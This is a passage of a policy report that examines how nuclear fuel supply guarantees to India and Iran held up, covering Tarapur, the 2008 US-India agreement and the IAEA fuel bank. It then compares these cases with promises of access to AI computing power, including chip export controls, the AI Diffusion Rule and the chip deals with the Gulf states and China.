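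The deal required Iran to give up most of its uranium stock months before it received any fuel. Iranian officials proposed handing over the uranium in Iran at the same time as they received the fuel. The other governments refused, because making the fuel would take about a year and they wanted the uranium out of Iran first. Iran also did not want France in the deal, according to IDSA, an Indian defense research institute, though Soltanieh said France could take part with Russia as the main supplier.

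A spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organization had warned on 10 October that Iran would provide the reactor's fuel itself if the agreements failed, according to a US diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2009). Iran began enriching to 20% on 9 February 2010. On 18 February, it reminded the IAEA in a letter that the United States had not honored its contract for the same reactor, according to IRNA's *Iran's new letter on TRR fuel provision delivered to Amano published* (2010). The note with the four complaints followed on 1 March. On 4 March, Soltanieh called the reactor's fuel a test of suppliers' "political and good will", according to IRNA's *Iran asks intl. community to test suppliers' political, good will* (2010).

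In May, Brazil and Turkey persuaded Iran to store the 1,200 kg in Turkey until the fuel arrived. Iran had since enriched more uranium, so 1,200 kg was only about half its stock, and it intended to keep enriching to 20%. The United States and its partners rejected the plan, and the UN Security Council imposed new sanctions in June.

This is the strongest evidence that a fuel dispute changed what Iran did. Iran had a working reactor that needed fuel and a history of refusals over that reactor, and it raised its enrichment level within months of the talks stalling. Going from 20% to weapons grade takes much less work than getting to 20%, so Western governments ended up with a worse problem than the one the exchange was meant to solve. But Iran may have wanted to enrich to 20% anyway and used the reactor as an acceptable reason.

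### Free fuel, and why Iran refused it

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran could enrich uranium to 3.67% but keep only a small stock of it. President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018, although Iran was complying. Soghom's *In Sharp Reversal, Trump’s Envoy Rejects Tehran’s Right to Uranium Enrichment* reports that when talks resumed in April 2025, Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, twice hinted that the United States might tolerate low-level enrichment and then retreated. Within weeks he was calling enrichment a "very, very clear red line", as quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Highly Enriched Uranium Stand-Off May Scuttle New Iran Deal*. In June, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites while talks were under way.

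The two governments tried again in February 2026. Iran offered to stop enriching for several years and then to enrich only as much uranium as its planned reactors needed, at up to 20%, without stockpiling uranium gas. The Arms Control Association thought the reactor plan was probably too ambitious and the limits too loose, but considered the proposal an opening offer. FDD (2026), a Washington research group that favors a hard line on Iran, argued that allowing even "token" enrichment would be a grave mistake because Iran would keep the plants it needed to go further.

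Washington replied with an offer of fuel. American officials described its terms in several ways:

- Unnamed officials spoke of "free nuclear fuel forever", according to Davenport (2026), in *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks*.
- Witkoff told Fox News that the United States would have paid for the fuel during ten years without enrichment, as quoted in Sputnik's *US Allegedly Offered Fuel Swap For Iranian Halt On Uranium Enrichment* (2026). He told reporters that the free fuel was for research reactors, whereas TASS's *US offered Iran free nuclear fuel for 10-year uranium enrichment halt*, citing Axios, reported that it was for power plants.
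- The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said Iran would also have received sanctions relief and American investment, but would have had to dismantle its enrichment plants permanently, according to Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based in London.
- In September, Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the United Nations, said the United States had offered to sell Iran uranium, according to the Grenada Chronicle's *Mike Waltz* (2026).

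These versions differ on the price, the duration and what Iran would give up. A buyer would need to know all three before closing its own plants. Davenport could not establish whether the negotiators had discussed any assurance of continued supply. If the fuel came from the United States, Iran would first need a nuclear cooperation agreement that Congress could block, the same weakness India discovered at Tarapur.

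Witkoff said the Iranians rejected the free fuel as "an assault on our dignity" and insisted on their right to enrich. He took this as a sign that they wanted only enrichment. But Iran has long argued that the NPT's promise of peaceful nuclear cooperation includes that right, so its answer is weak evidence of its intentions. It does suggest that a better fuel guarantee would not have been enough by itself, because supplying more fuel would not resolve a claim about sovereignty.

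On 28 February, two days after the last meeting, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The war gave Iranian officials a more recent reason for distrust than Eurodif. In October the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said Iran would not trust Washington in negotiations because earlier diplomacy had ended in war, according to Sputnik's *'We have no trust in the Americans'* (2026). According to the Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*, he also said that fighting had resumed 15 days after a ceasefire agreement in June, and asked what use a deal would be if someone violated it two months later. He wanted assurances against attack, which no fuel supplier can give.

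The wars also exposed a weakness in making fuel at home, which protected Iran against a supplier's refusal but not against attacks on its plants. The attacks of June 2025 destroyed two enrichment plants at Natanz and left Iran's most highly enriched uranium probably intact but out of reach.

### A shared plant

Several proposals aimed to get around the dispute through a regional consortium, in which neighboring countries would jointly own an enrichment plant. Before the war, a senior Iranian official told Reuters that Iran would seriously consider joining one if the United States recognized Iran's right to enrich, according to Mint's *Iran signals willingness to make nuclear concessions in exchange for sanctions relief*. The Arms Control Association's *Trump’s Chaotic and Reckless Iran Nuclear Policy* recommended limited Iranian enrichment within a consortium of Gulf states. After the June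 agreement, the association's *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* suggested that Iran explore regional fuel production during a suspension of enrichment.

The difficulty is where to put the plant. If it were in another Gulf state, Iran would again own shares in a foreign plant whose host could stop deliveries, as it did at Tricastin. A plant in Iran would remove that risk, but Washington did not want the centrifuges there. According to Iran International's *Iran accepted uranium dilution, but US backed out, MP says* (2026), Ali Nikzad, a deputy speaker of Iran's parliament, said in April that the two sides had planned a consortium inside Iran, with American and Saudi participation, but only to dilute enriched uranium. He claimed that the United States had backed out.

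The offers continued into the autumn. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said America could supply fuel if Iran gave up enrichment, according to the Azerbaijani news site Зеркало.az (*США готовы поставлять Ирану ядерное топливо в обмен на отказ от обогащения*, 2026). Later that month Trump offered to ease sanctions and release frozen assets in return for nuclear concessions, Ravid (2026) reported in *Trump offers Iran economic relief for concrete nuclear concessions*.

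Iran's position on its existing stock is unclear. Unnamed sources cited in *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (Harisi, 2026) said Iran had offered to dilute its highly enriched uranium and transfer it to a third party. Iran's security chief later insisted that the uranium would not leave the country (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*).

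In November, *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (Weiss, 2026) relayed an Al Arabiya report that Washington had accepted enrichment to 3.67% on Iranian soil, the same level as in 2015. Six days later, Iran's foreign ministry denied holding any recent nuclear talks and said it would not suspend or reduce enrichment to get a deal (Sputnik, *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately*, 2026). If the Al Arabiya report was right, the United States had moved away from offering fuel as a substitute for enrichment.

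### Buyers who did not build

Canada's uranium embargo of 1977 suggests that interruptions don't regularly drive buyers to enrich. The embargo cut off buyers in Japan, Switzerland and the European Community until they accepted stricter terms. Switzerland never built an enrichment plant, and Belgium and Italy relied on their shares in Eurodif and on other foreign suppliers. Japan did build a plant, but its centrifuge program dated from the early 1970s. West Germany and the Netherlands were already partners in Urenco.

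The embargo is an imperfect comparison with Tarapur. It lasted about a year, affected natural uranium that other countries also sold, and came from an ally. Ending it did not require any of the buyers to open secret plants to inspectors.

South Africa, Argentina and Spain are closer to India's case. The NNPA's 1980 deadline also applied to them, and they had not joined the NPT either. South Africa had announced its own enrichment process in 1970, before anyone cut off its fuel. Argentina secretly began building an enrichment plant in 1978, the year the act passed, and blamed American restrictions when it revealed the plant in 1983. Spain built no enrichment plant and kept buying from Eurodif. Argentina is probably the best example of a cutoff leading to enrichment, though its military government had other reasons to want the technology.

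An interruption in fuel supply therefore does not reliably lead a buyer to enrich uranium. The buyers that began enriching generally had a weapons program, a military rival or an older ambition to master the technology, while the others could turn to allies or other sellers. In India and Iran, withheld fuel seems to have influenced particular decisions, such as testing plutonium fuel at Tarapur and enriching to 20% in 2010, more than the original choice to develop a fuel cycle.

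The dates can rule out some causes, but they don't show what persuaded the people who decided. Iran has not published records of its 1985 decision, and it gave its later explanations after inspectors had started asking questions. No one can know whether either country would have stopped short of enrichment if every shipment had arrived, but India's interest in submarines and Iran's war with Iraq suggest that they probably would not have.

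## What guarantees came afterwards, and would they have worked?

Governments designed most of the later fuel guarantees between 2005 and 2011, when the United States was reopening nuclear trade with India and Iran's enrichment plants were alarming the countries negotiating with it. A fair test of these guarantees is whether they would have delivered fuel to India in April 1981, when the United States told it to expect no more, and to Iran in July 1991, when France refused its request.

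### The fuel clauses of the 2008 agreement

The agreement on civil nuclear trade between the United States and India came into force on 6 December 2008 for forty years. The fuel assurances are in Article 5.6 of the *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States of America* and India, whose text the two governments settled in July 2007:

- The United States would join India in seeking a fuel supply agreement between India and the IAEA.
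- It would support an Indian effort to build a strategic reserve against disruption "over the lifetime of India's reactors".
- If supply failed anyway, the two governments would convene a group of friendly supplier countries, such as Russia, France and the United Kingdom, to restore it.
- India would put its civilian plants under permanent safeguards, through an agreement with the IAEA that would also provide for "corrective measures" to keep its reactors running if foreign fuel stopped.

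The 1963 promise was stronger than the 2008 one. In 1963 the American government promised to sell India all the fuel Tarapur required, whereas in 2008 it promised to support, seek and convene. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2012) calls the 1963 guarantee anomalous. Other American agreements of this kind authorize trade and set its terms but don't guarantee any fuel.

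Some of the less prominent clauses deal more directly with what went wrong at Tarapur. In 1979 and 1980 the State Department took almost nine months to answer one of the NRC's questions about India. Under these clauses, an agency that cannot process an export application within two months must explain why on request. If the application is refused, or delayed by more than four months, the applicant's government can call for urgent consultations, which must begin within 30 days.

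The new agreement also lets India import enough fuel to run its reactors for their lifetime. The 1963 agreement had limited India's stock to one full loading, plus whatever both governments considered necessary. At the American price of early 1975, enriching a year's fuel for Tarapur cost about $2.4 million. Enriching twelve years' worth would have cost less than $30 million, not counting the uranium, so the limit was probably a bigger obstacle to a large reserve than the cost.

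But the 2008 agreement is easier to leave. Either government can terminate it on a year's notice, and can stop cooperating sooner if it decides that consultations have failed. The two sides must consider whether a changed security environment or another state's actions led to the dispute, which would help India if it tested a weapon in response to a test by Pakistan or China. A government that ends cooperation can also demand the return of what it supplied, but must first consult the other side and pay the market value and the costs of removal. A reserve of American uranium would therefore be less secure than one bought from a country that had no right to demand it back.

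If the agreement were terminated, India's safeguards duties and the clause on corrective measures would survive, but the other fuel assurances would not. Nobody has defined the corrective measures, which Anil Kakodkar, who chaired India's Atomic Energy Commission, called "unspecified sovereign actions". The State Department said they could not weaken safeguards on American material. Their main value may be as a threat, like India's hints in 1980 that it would reprocess Tarapur's used fuel.

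### What Congress added

The Hyde Act of December 2006, which allowed the president to exempt an agreement with India from the full-scope safeguards requirement, had already limited the assurances. Under the Act, American policy was to try to prevent other countries from supplying India if the United States stopped its own nuclear exports there under American law. Any fuel reserve provided to India was to be in proportion to "reasonable reactor operating requirements", which could mean much less than a reactor's lifetime supply. Congress repeated both provisions when it approved the agreement in October 2008.

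President Bush weakened the assurances further when he sent the agreement to Congress that September, describing them as political commitments that the agreement did not make legally binding. Under the law approving the agreement, the United States then adopted the interpretation that the president and his officials had given Congress before 20 September 2008. This made it harder for a later administration to argue that Article 5.6 obliged it to provide fuel.

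In India, critics on the left and right objected that Washington had kept the right to end supply, particularly after a nuclear test. The government answered that it would be guided by the text of the agreement, not by what American officials had told Congress. This was reasonable under international law, because one party cannot change an agreement by explaining it differently to its own legislature. But even without the Hyde Act, the text supports the critics' objection, because it allows either side to leave and subjects cooperation to national law.

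The 2008 agreement would probably not have produced American fuel in 1981, because an American statute blocked it. Its clause on friendly suppliers roughly describes what the American and Indian governments did in 1982, when they brought in France. But under the Hyde Act's policy, American officials would have been expected to discourage France from supplying the fuel.

### India's other suppliers

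The American deal helped India most by allowing it to buy from other countries. In September 2008, at Washington's urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its requirement for full-scope safeguards. Several members wanted the exemption to end if India tested a weapon, but the final text contains no such condition. Each government can decide whether to sell, and a common cutoff would require consensus within the group.

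India soon had several sellers. The French company Areva agreed in December 2008 to supply 300 tonnes of uranium, and had supplied it by March 2012. Kazakhstan's state uranium company agreed in January 2009 to supply natural uranium for six years. The Russian fuel company TVEL reportedly signed a contract the following month, and Canada concluded an agreement in 2010 that covered uranium sales. India also signed agreements with Namibia and Mongolia, though these were less definite.

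According to the Indian foreign ministry, an agreement with Russia initialed in December 2009 provided for Russian fuel to continue even if the agreement itself ended. The United States had avoided making that promise. American companies had not begun nuclear trade with India by June 2012, partly because a 2010 Indian law made reactor suppliers as well as operators liable for accidents, so Washington had no fuel deliveries to stop in those first years.

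Most of India's reactors use natural uranium, which several countries can sell. Tarapur and the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam need enriched fuel, for which India has fewer possible suppliers. India's 2006 separation plan left eight of its 22 power reactors outside safeguards. Those eight cannot use imported uranium, so a foreign cutoff cannot stop them.

A stock in India gives it time to find another seller. India had its agreement with the IAEA describe support for a strategic reserve as an "essential basis" for its acceptance of safeguards. The Hyde Act's limit is a statement of American policy, so it does not prevent India from storing uranium bought elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service suggested that India might want a stock in case it tested another weapon and lost its suppliers.

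Having several suppliers would have helped India in 1981 if the 1963 agreement had not required it to run Tarapur only on American fuel. It would have helped less in 1993, when France stopped deliveries under a rule that the other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group had also adopted. Iran's problem in 1991 was different, because a second seller would also have asked which reactor the uranium was for.

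### The IAEA's bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA's fuel bank was meant to put some enriched uranium beyond the control of any supplier government. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organization, offered $50 million for a bank if governments gave another $100 million and the agency's board approved the plan. The board approved it in December 2010, by 28 votes to none with six abstentions, as Horner reported in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*. Many developing countries feared that such schemes would restrict their right to enrich uranium, so the IAEA specified in the plan that states could use the bank without giving up that right.

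The IAEA owns the uranium, and the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan stores it. The bank opened in October 2019 and reached its full 90 tonnes that December. According to Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*, this is enough for one full core of a typical 1,000-megawatt light-water reactor, or three partial reloads.

A country has to meet four conditions to receive any of it, according to Arms Control Today (2015):

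1. The supply of enriched uranium to one of its nuclear power plants has broken down.
2. It cannot get the uranium from the market, from another government or by any other means.
3. It has full-scope safeguards and is complying with them.
4. It has signed a supply agreement with the IAEA and paid the full cost of replacing the uranium.

The IAEA's Director General decides whether a country qualifies. A country cannot qualify while the agency's board is considering a safeguards problem there. Harvey, in *From Theory to Reality*, argued that fixed criteria and a neutral decision-maker make the assurance credible, and that a majority of the 35 board members could reject a false accusation. He conceded that a government already in dispute with the agency, such as Iran's, might not consider it neutral.

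India would have failed the third condition in 1981 because it refused full-scope safeguards. It voted for the bank in 2010 even though India still could not use it. The bank would have held enough uranium to cover the gap of about two years between the American statement of April 1981 and the arrival of French fuel. India was asking for just under 20 tonnes a year for Tarapur, so the bank could have met those requests for three to four and a half years, depending on whether the 90 tonnes includes the fluorine in the stored compound.

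Iran might have met the third condition in 1991, because it had joined the NPT and inspectors had not yet discovered its secret work on centrifuges. It would have failed the first, because it had no operating power plant whose fuel supply could be interrupted. The bank also could not have supplied the Tehran Research Reactor, because the bank was planned for power plants and uranium enriched to less than 5%. The safeguards condition has since become a serious obstacle. According to IAEA (2026), the agency had decided by the end of June 2025 to withdraw all its inspectors from Iran for safety reasons. Without inspections, the agency cannot easily confirm that a country has not diverted nuclear material.

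John Ritch, then head of the World Nuclear Association, an industry group, doubted that anyone would need the bank. In World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank*, he said no one had explained why governments that had denied fuel to a country in good standing would then supply it through the IAEA. The IAEA already owns the uranium, so those governments would not have to supply it, which partly answers his objection. Compliant buyers can also lose their fuel, as Japan and others did when Canada withheld uranium in 1977. But those buyers could buy from other sellers, so they probably would not have met the bank's second condition.

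The bank still depends on the cooperation of several governments. The IAEA needed a site agreement with Kazakhstan and, because Kazakhstan has no ocean port, transit agreements with Russia and China. The first shipment to the bank went from France through Russia by truck, ship and train, and took more than four weeks. A buyer on bad terms with both Russia and China could have difficulty getting fuel out.

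The bank holds uranium hexafluoride, which a buyer would still need to have made into fuel. India had its own fabrication plant at Hyderabad, but a country with its first reactor would probably need a foreign company, whose government could also refuse.

The plant's operator reported in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* that no country had asked for any of the uranium since the bank opened. Nobody has therefore tested how the IAEA would handle a request opposed by a powerful member. The lack of requests does not show that the bank is useless, because the agency intended it for rare use.

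### Reserves that suppliers control

Russia's reserve at Angarsk, in Siberia, is larger than the IAEA's. It holds 120 tonnes of uranium enriched to between 2% and 4.95%, which the IAEA valued at about $250 million in 2010. An agreement reproduced in UNIDIR's *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2023) requires Russia to deliver uranium to the agency in St Petersburg when the Director General requests it. Russia also agreed to arrange the necessary export licenses, which addresses the problem that stopped Tarapur's shipments.

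But Russia owns the uranium until it delivers it, and either side can end the agreement on a year's notice. If Russia refused to deliver, the agency could only consult with it. The reserve could therefore help a buyer cut off by another supplier, but it offers little protection against a cutoff by Russia. India would not have qualified in 1981, because recipients must have full-scope safeguards. Iran would have had no use for the uranium in 1991, because recipients may use it only in power plants.

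The United States created its own reserve from surplus weapons material. In 2005 the Energy Department set aside 17.4 tonnes of highly enriched uranium to dilute into reactor fuel for foreign buyers with "good nonproliferation credentials" (Federal Register, 2011). The reserve would not have helped India in 1981, when the obstacle was American law, not a shortage of uranium. Iran could hardly have expected help from Washington in 1991 either.

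Britain proposed an assurance that required no stock of uranium. A supplier government would promise to allow exports under an existing contract if the IAEA certified that the buyer met its safeguards obligations. The IAEA's board approved a model agreement for this in March 2011. The assurance came closer than the reserves to preventing a political refusal, but Harvey noted that no court could penalize a government that broke the promise. According to the IAEA's description, the agreement also lets suppliers insist on their published export standards. If that includes standards adopted later, a legislature could still impose new conditions on existing contracts, as Congress did in 1978.

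India could not have used the British arrangement, because it had not joined the NPT. Iran would have needed an existing supply contract, and France held that Iran's contract had expired the year before.

Russia also offered part-ownership, as Eurodif had, through an international enrichment center at Angarsk. Partners receive dividends and preferential access to enrichment services, but Russia keeps the technology and a majority of the shares. Russian law governs the company, much as French law governed Eurodif. Ukraine acquired a 10% stake in October 2010, less than four years before Russia annexed Crimea.

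### The Russian fuel Iran accepted

Iran relies on Russia to supply fuel for the Bushehr reactor and take it back after use, under an agreement signed in February 2005. The first deliveries arrived in December 2007, more than three years before the reactor began producing electricity. The fuel came as finished assemblies, so Iran did not need another country to make them from uranium. The UN Security Council had allowed such deliveries in Resolution 1737, the same resolution that stopped Iran's Eurodif dividends.

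Earlier in 2007 Russia had delayed the fuel, and its contractor blamed late payments. Iran denied paying late, and press reports linked the delay to international pressure over enrichment. Russia eventually delivered the fuel while Iran was still enriching uranium.

Iran could accept these terms because they did not require it to close its own plants. Russia had a commercial interest in completing the reactor and keeping it running. Other governments could accept the deal because the plutonium in the used fuel would leave Iran. But Iran still depended on one supplier, and its main protection if that supplier refused to deliver was whatever fresh fuel it already held.

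A similar arrangement might have made American officials more comfortable with supplying Tarapur, but it would have weakened India's bargaining position. The large stock of used fuel in India gave Washington a strong reason to preserve the 1963 agreement and help find another supplier. If the United States had removed that fuel every year, it would have had less to lose by stopping deliveries.

A contract like Bushehr's would not have brought Iran fuel immediately in 1991, because there was no finished reactor to receive it. But it would have tied deliveries to the completion of a reactor. Iran's Eurodif share had given it a claim to enrichment that was not tied to any reactor.

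### Protection against a political refusal

The safeguards most useful against an accident, a strike or a bankruptcy would not necessarily have helped India in 1981 or Iran in 1991, since neither had lost fuel through a company's failure.

| Protection | If a company cannot deliver | If a government refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Several sellers in one country | Useful | No protection |
| Sellers in several countries | Useful | Useful, unless their governments adopt the same rule |
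| Fuel stored in the buyer's country | Useful until it runs out | Useful until it runs out, if the supplier cannot recall it |
| IAEA-owned uranium | Not intended for ordinary commercial failures | Useful to a buyer in good standing, if transit countries cooperate |
| A reserve held by a supplier state | Depends on that state's rules | No protection if that state is the one refusing |
| Shares in a foreign plant | May give priority over other customers | Little protection against the host state |

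The IAEA and Russian reserves are meant for disruptions unrelated to commercial, technical or non-proliferation problems. The market is supposed to deal with commercial and technical problems, so the reserves are for a country that has kept its safeguards promises but lost its fuel through some other political dispute. India's dispute was about non-proliferation from the start, so it was not the kind of disruption they are meant for.

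Several years of stored fuel of its own and permission to buy from other suppliers would have protected India best. The 1963 agreement restricted both. The later agreement removed those restrictions, although it promised less American fuel. Iran could have used stored fuel only after completing a reactor, so no fuel guarantee would have made the Eurodif uranium useful to it in 1991.

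## What has been promised about access to AI compute, and how have the promises held?

An organization can get AI computing power by buying chips, renting capacity in another company's data center, or paying to use a model that someone else runs. A promise of continued access means something different in each case, because different people can stop the supply, some much faster than others.

### Chips, rented capacity and hosted models

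A chip buyer is most exposed before delivery. The designer, usually Nvidia, can turn down the order, the factory can decline to make the chips, and the US government can refuse an export license or start to require one. US export regulations also let the government revise, suspend or revoke a license it has already granted, without notice.

Buyers are safer after delivery, because chips don't normally need the seller's permission to keep running and the technology for switching them off remotely is years away. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that such on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to get into enough of the world's chips. But Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that the most advanced chips are hard to stockpile because newer generations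 make them uncompetitive within months or years. A company that wants to train leading models therefore has to keep buying, while one that only runs an existing model can use old chips for longer.

A customer who rents capacity can lose it in minutes if the operator closes the account. The government of the country hosting the data center can order the closure, and the US government can pressure the operator by threatening to withhold the operator's next shipment of chips. Many customers have no domestic alternative. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%.

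The developer of a hosted model can cut a customer off just as fast. It can also reduce the service by retiring a version or refusing certain kinds of request. Prices for using models have fallen steeply, but Gomes argues that this only moves the dependence from hardware to the company that runs the model. Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone can download their trained parameters and nobody can recall the copies. Users still need hardware to run them, though the smaller ones work on ordinary servers.

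### Proposals that trade access for restraint

Most proposals for guaranteed access offer it in return for accepting limits or inspections. Belfield describes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards for the most powerful AI systems, monitor compliance and promote access to the technology, including help with skills and computing infrastructure. This combination of oversight and promotion is modelled on the IAEA's statute. A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would play the role of the NPT. Its members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states found to comply with the agency's standards.

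A compliant state would gain permission to buy, but no promise of a particular quantity or price. A state that was refused could come into compliance and the members could then reassess, but the governments that had refused it would still decide. Belfield says the agreement needs only a few members, since the companies that matter are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He expects that large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent the arrangement if they had no effective AI regulation and lost access.

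*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a similar bargain. Hatz (2025) writes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that O'Keefe modeled it on Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. Member states would regulate their own leading AI developers, share the benefits of AI widely, and together limit non-members' access to essential supplies. An excluded state could lift those limits by joining. The promise to share benefits is much less definite than the restriction, because "benefits" could mean cheap access to a model, a data center, or anything in between.

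Another approach is to give the technology to an international body and let it decide who uses it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho and colleagues, 2023) proposed a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would develop or acquire advanced AI systems and distribute access to them, particularly in countries that would otherwise lack it. This was one of the paper's four models, and Ansari notes that each has precedents in existing international organizations. The partnership would provide the use of AI systems on conditions meant to prevent misuse, but a buyer could count on them only as long as the partnership had enough compute. It would need data centers in some country, new chips every few years, and the consent of whichever governments controlled both. Ho and colleagues did not propose a tribunal to which a country refused access could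 appeal.

Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) would go further, according to Hatz. They revive the idea of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, which proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear activities. They acknowledge that such an authority would take a great deal of sovereignty from states and has no modern precedent. It could allocate compute as well as restrict it, but a country it refused would have no other source of compute.

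*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop anyone from training a model above a set amount of computation, through export controls, production quotas, licenses and limits built into chips. It cites the NPT's bargain as a precedent. Users who stayed below the limit could keep training models, but nobody would be obliged to supply them with chips. Some of the proposed chips would also work only under a renewable license, so buyers would lose the main advantage of owning chips, which is that nobody can easily disable them after delivery.

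Gomes worries that restrictions without a lawful alternative send buyers to smugglers and unsupervised providers. He cites an American prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He wants an international body with functions like the IAEA's, and chips that can prove how their owners are using them, so that countries could run open-weight models under supervision. This would help a country with hardware avoid depending on a foreign model company, but a country without hardware would still have to obtain it.

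These proposals generally explain how to withhold compute in much more detail than how to supply it. Belfield sets out four stages for tracking and restricting chips, from serial numbers to remote enforcement, but describes benefit-sharing in a few sentences.

They differ on how far the nuclear comparison holds. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Belfield co-wrote, calls it imperfect but encouraging, because chips and enriched uranium are both hard to produce and possible to regulate. Belfield adds that fewer companies make chips. Each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

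The nuclear comparison is weakest for finished models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* finds no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of a model's weights. Knowing how to design a bomb is often not enough to build one, whereas anyone with a copy of a model and modest hardware can use it. The paper also warns that the nuclear rules grew out of decades of crises and ended up as a patchwork.

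Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She concluded that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a lesson. One example is the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control, which Moscow saw as a way to preserve the American lead. The four problem areas into which she sorts the literature are the early development of a technology, security strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules, and do not include reliable supply.

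### The quotas of January 2025

The most ambitious government attempt to set how much compute each country could have was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, issued it in the last week of the Biden administration. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes it as an ambitious framework for managing the spread of AI, built on earlier chip controls.

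The rule divided countries into three groups, as Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* summarizes. Eighteen allies, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, were exempt from the restrictions. About 120 countries could import only a limited number of chips. Declared adversaries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, could import none. The rule also covered the weights of advanced models and set security requirements for storing chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

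A country in the middle group had a basic quota equivalent to about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. A government that signed an agreement with Washington on security and export controls could double it. BIS was to presume approval of license applications until the quota ran out. The quota was mainly a limit, but it also gave buyers some idea of how much they could expect to receive.

BIS (2025) gave exporters 120 days, until 15 May, to comply with most of the rule, but the new administration withdrew it on 13 May. The department objected in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (BIS, 2025) that the rule had downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". It promised a replacement and "a bold, inclusive strategy" for sharing American AI with trusted countries.

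The withdrawal did not break a promise to any buyer, because the quotas were in a regulation that a later administration could cancel, and companies had not yet had to comply with it. Most countries in the middle group gained from the withdrawal. Before November 2026 the United States required chip licenses for about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), so buyers elsewhere generally needed none unless they had a Chinese parent company or some other restricted connection. But this depended on an instruction to BIS officials not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, which remained in the regulations for another eighteen months.

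### Deals with the Gulf and reversals on China

President Trump visited the Gulf the week the rule was withdrawn. He and the president of the United Arab Emirates announced a data-center campus in Abu Dhabi, planned to use five gigawatts of power. The UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. The press reported that the UAE planned to import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year.

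The first large approvals took another six months. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized two companies, G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. Press reports had given a much higher number, but the US government had never published that number as a commitment. The Gulf states still needed a license for the chips, even though their purchases had political backing.

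American policy on sales to China changed direction several times:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | The United States tightens its limits, and Nvidia designs a less powerful chip, the H20, to comply with them |
| April 2025 | The government requires a license for the H20 |
| July 2025 | Nvidia says the government has assured it that it will get licenses |
| August 2025 | Nvidia and its rival AMD agree to pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales |
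| December 2025 | Trump says he will allow sales of the more powerful H200, with 25% going to the government |
| January 2026 | BIS begins to review H200 applications case by case |

The clearest promise was the US government's assurance to Nvidia in July 2025 that it would grant licenses to sell the H20 chip to China. The government kept that promise but added a charge that Nvidia had not mentioned when it announced the assurance. Chinese buyers received no assurance, and their own government discouraged them from buying the H20 once it was available again.

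Chinese companies' purchases outside China caused another dispute. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell models needed a license if the buyer's ultimate parent was in China, wherever the buyer was. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that an 18-month enforcement gap might have let Chinese firms buy such chips without licenses, and that Trump administration officials disputed whether there had been a gap.

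The administration also wanted to sell more AI abroad. A July 2025 executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, created a program for groups of companies that offer foreign customers a complete package, from chips and data centers to models and applications. The government would help the American sellers in selected groups with financing and diplomacy, but they must still comply with export controls. The order does not promise foreign buyers that the chips, or the models running on them, will remain available.

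### The replacement of November 2026

The promised replacement for the Diffusion Rule was issued on 15 November 2026 and took effect four days later. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around export controls by renting computing power in third countries. The announcement described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says this wording suggests that the agencies had disagreed about issuing it.

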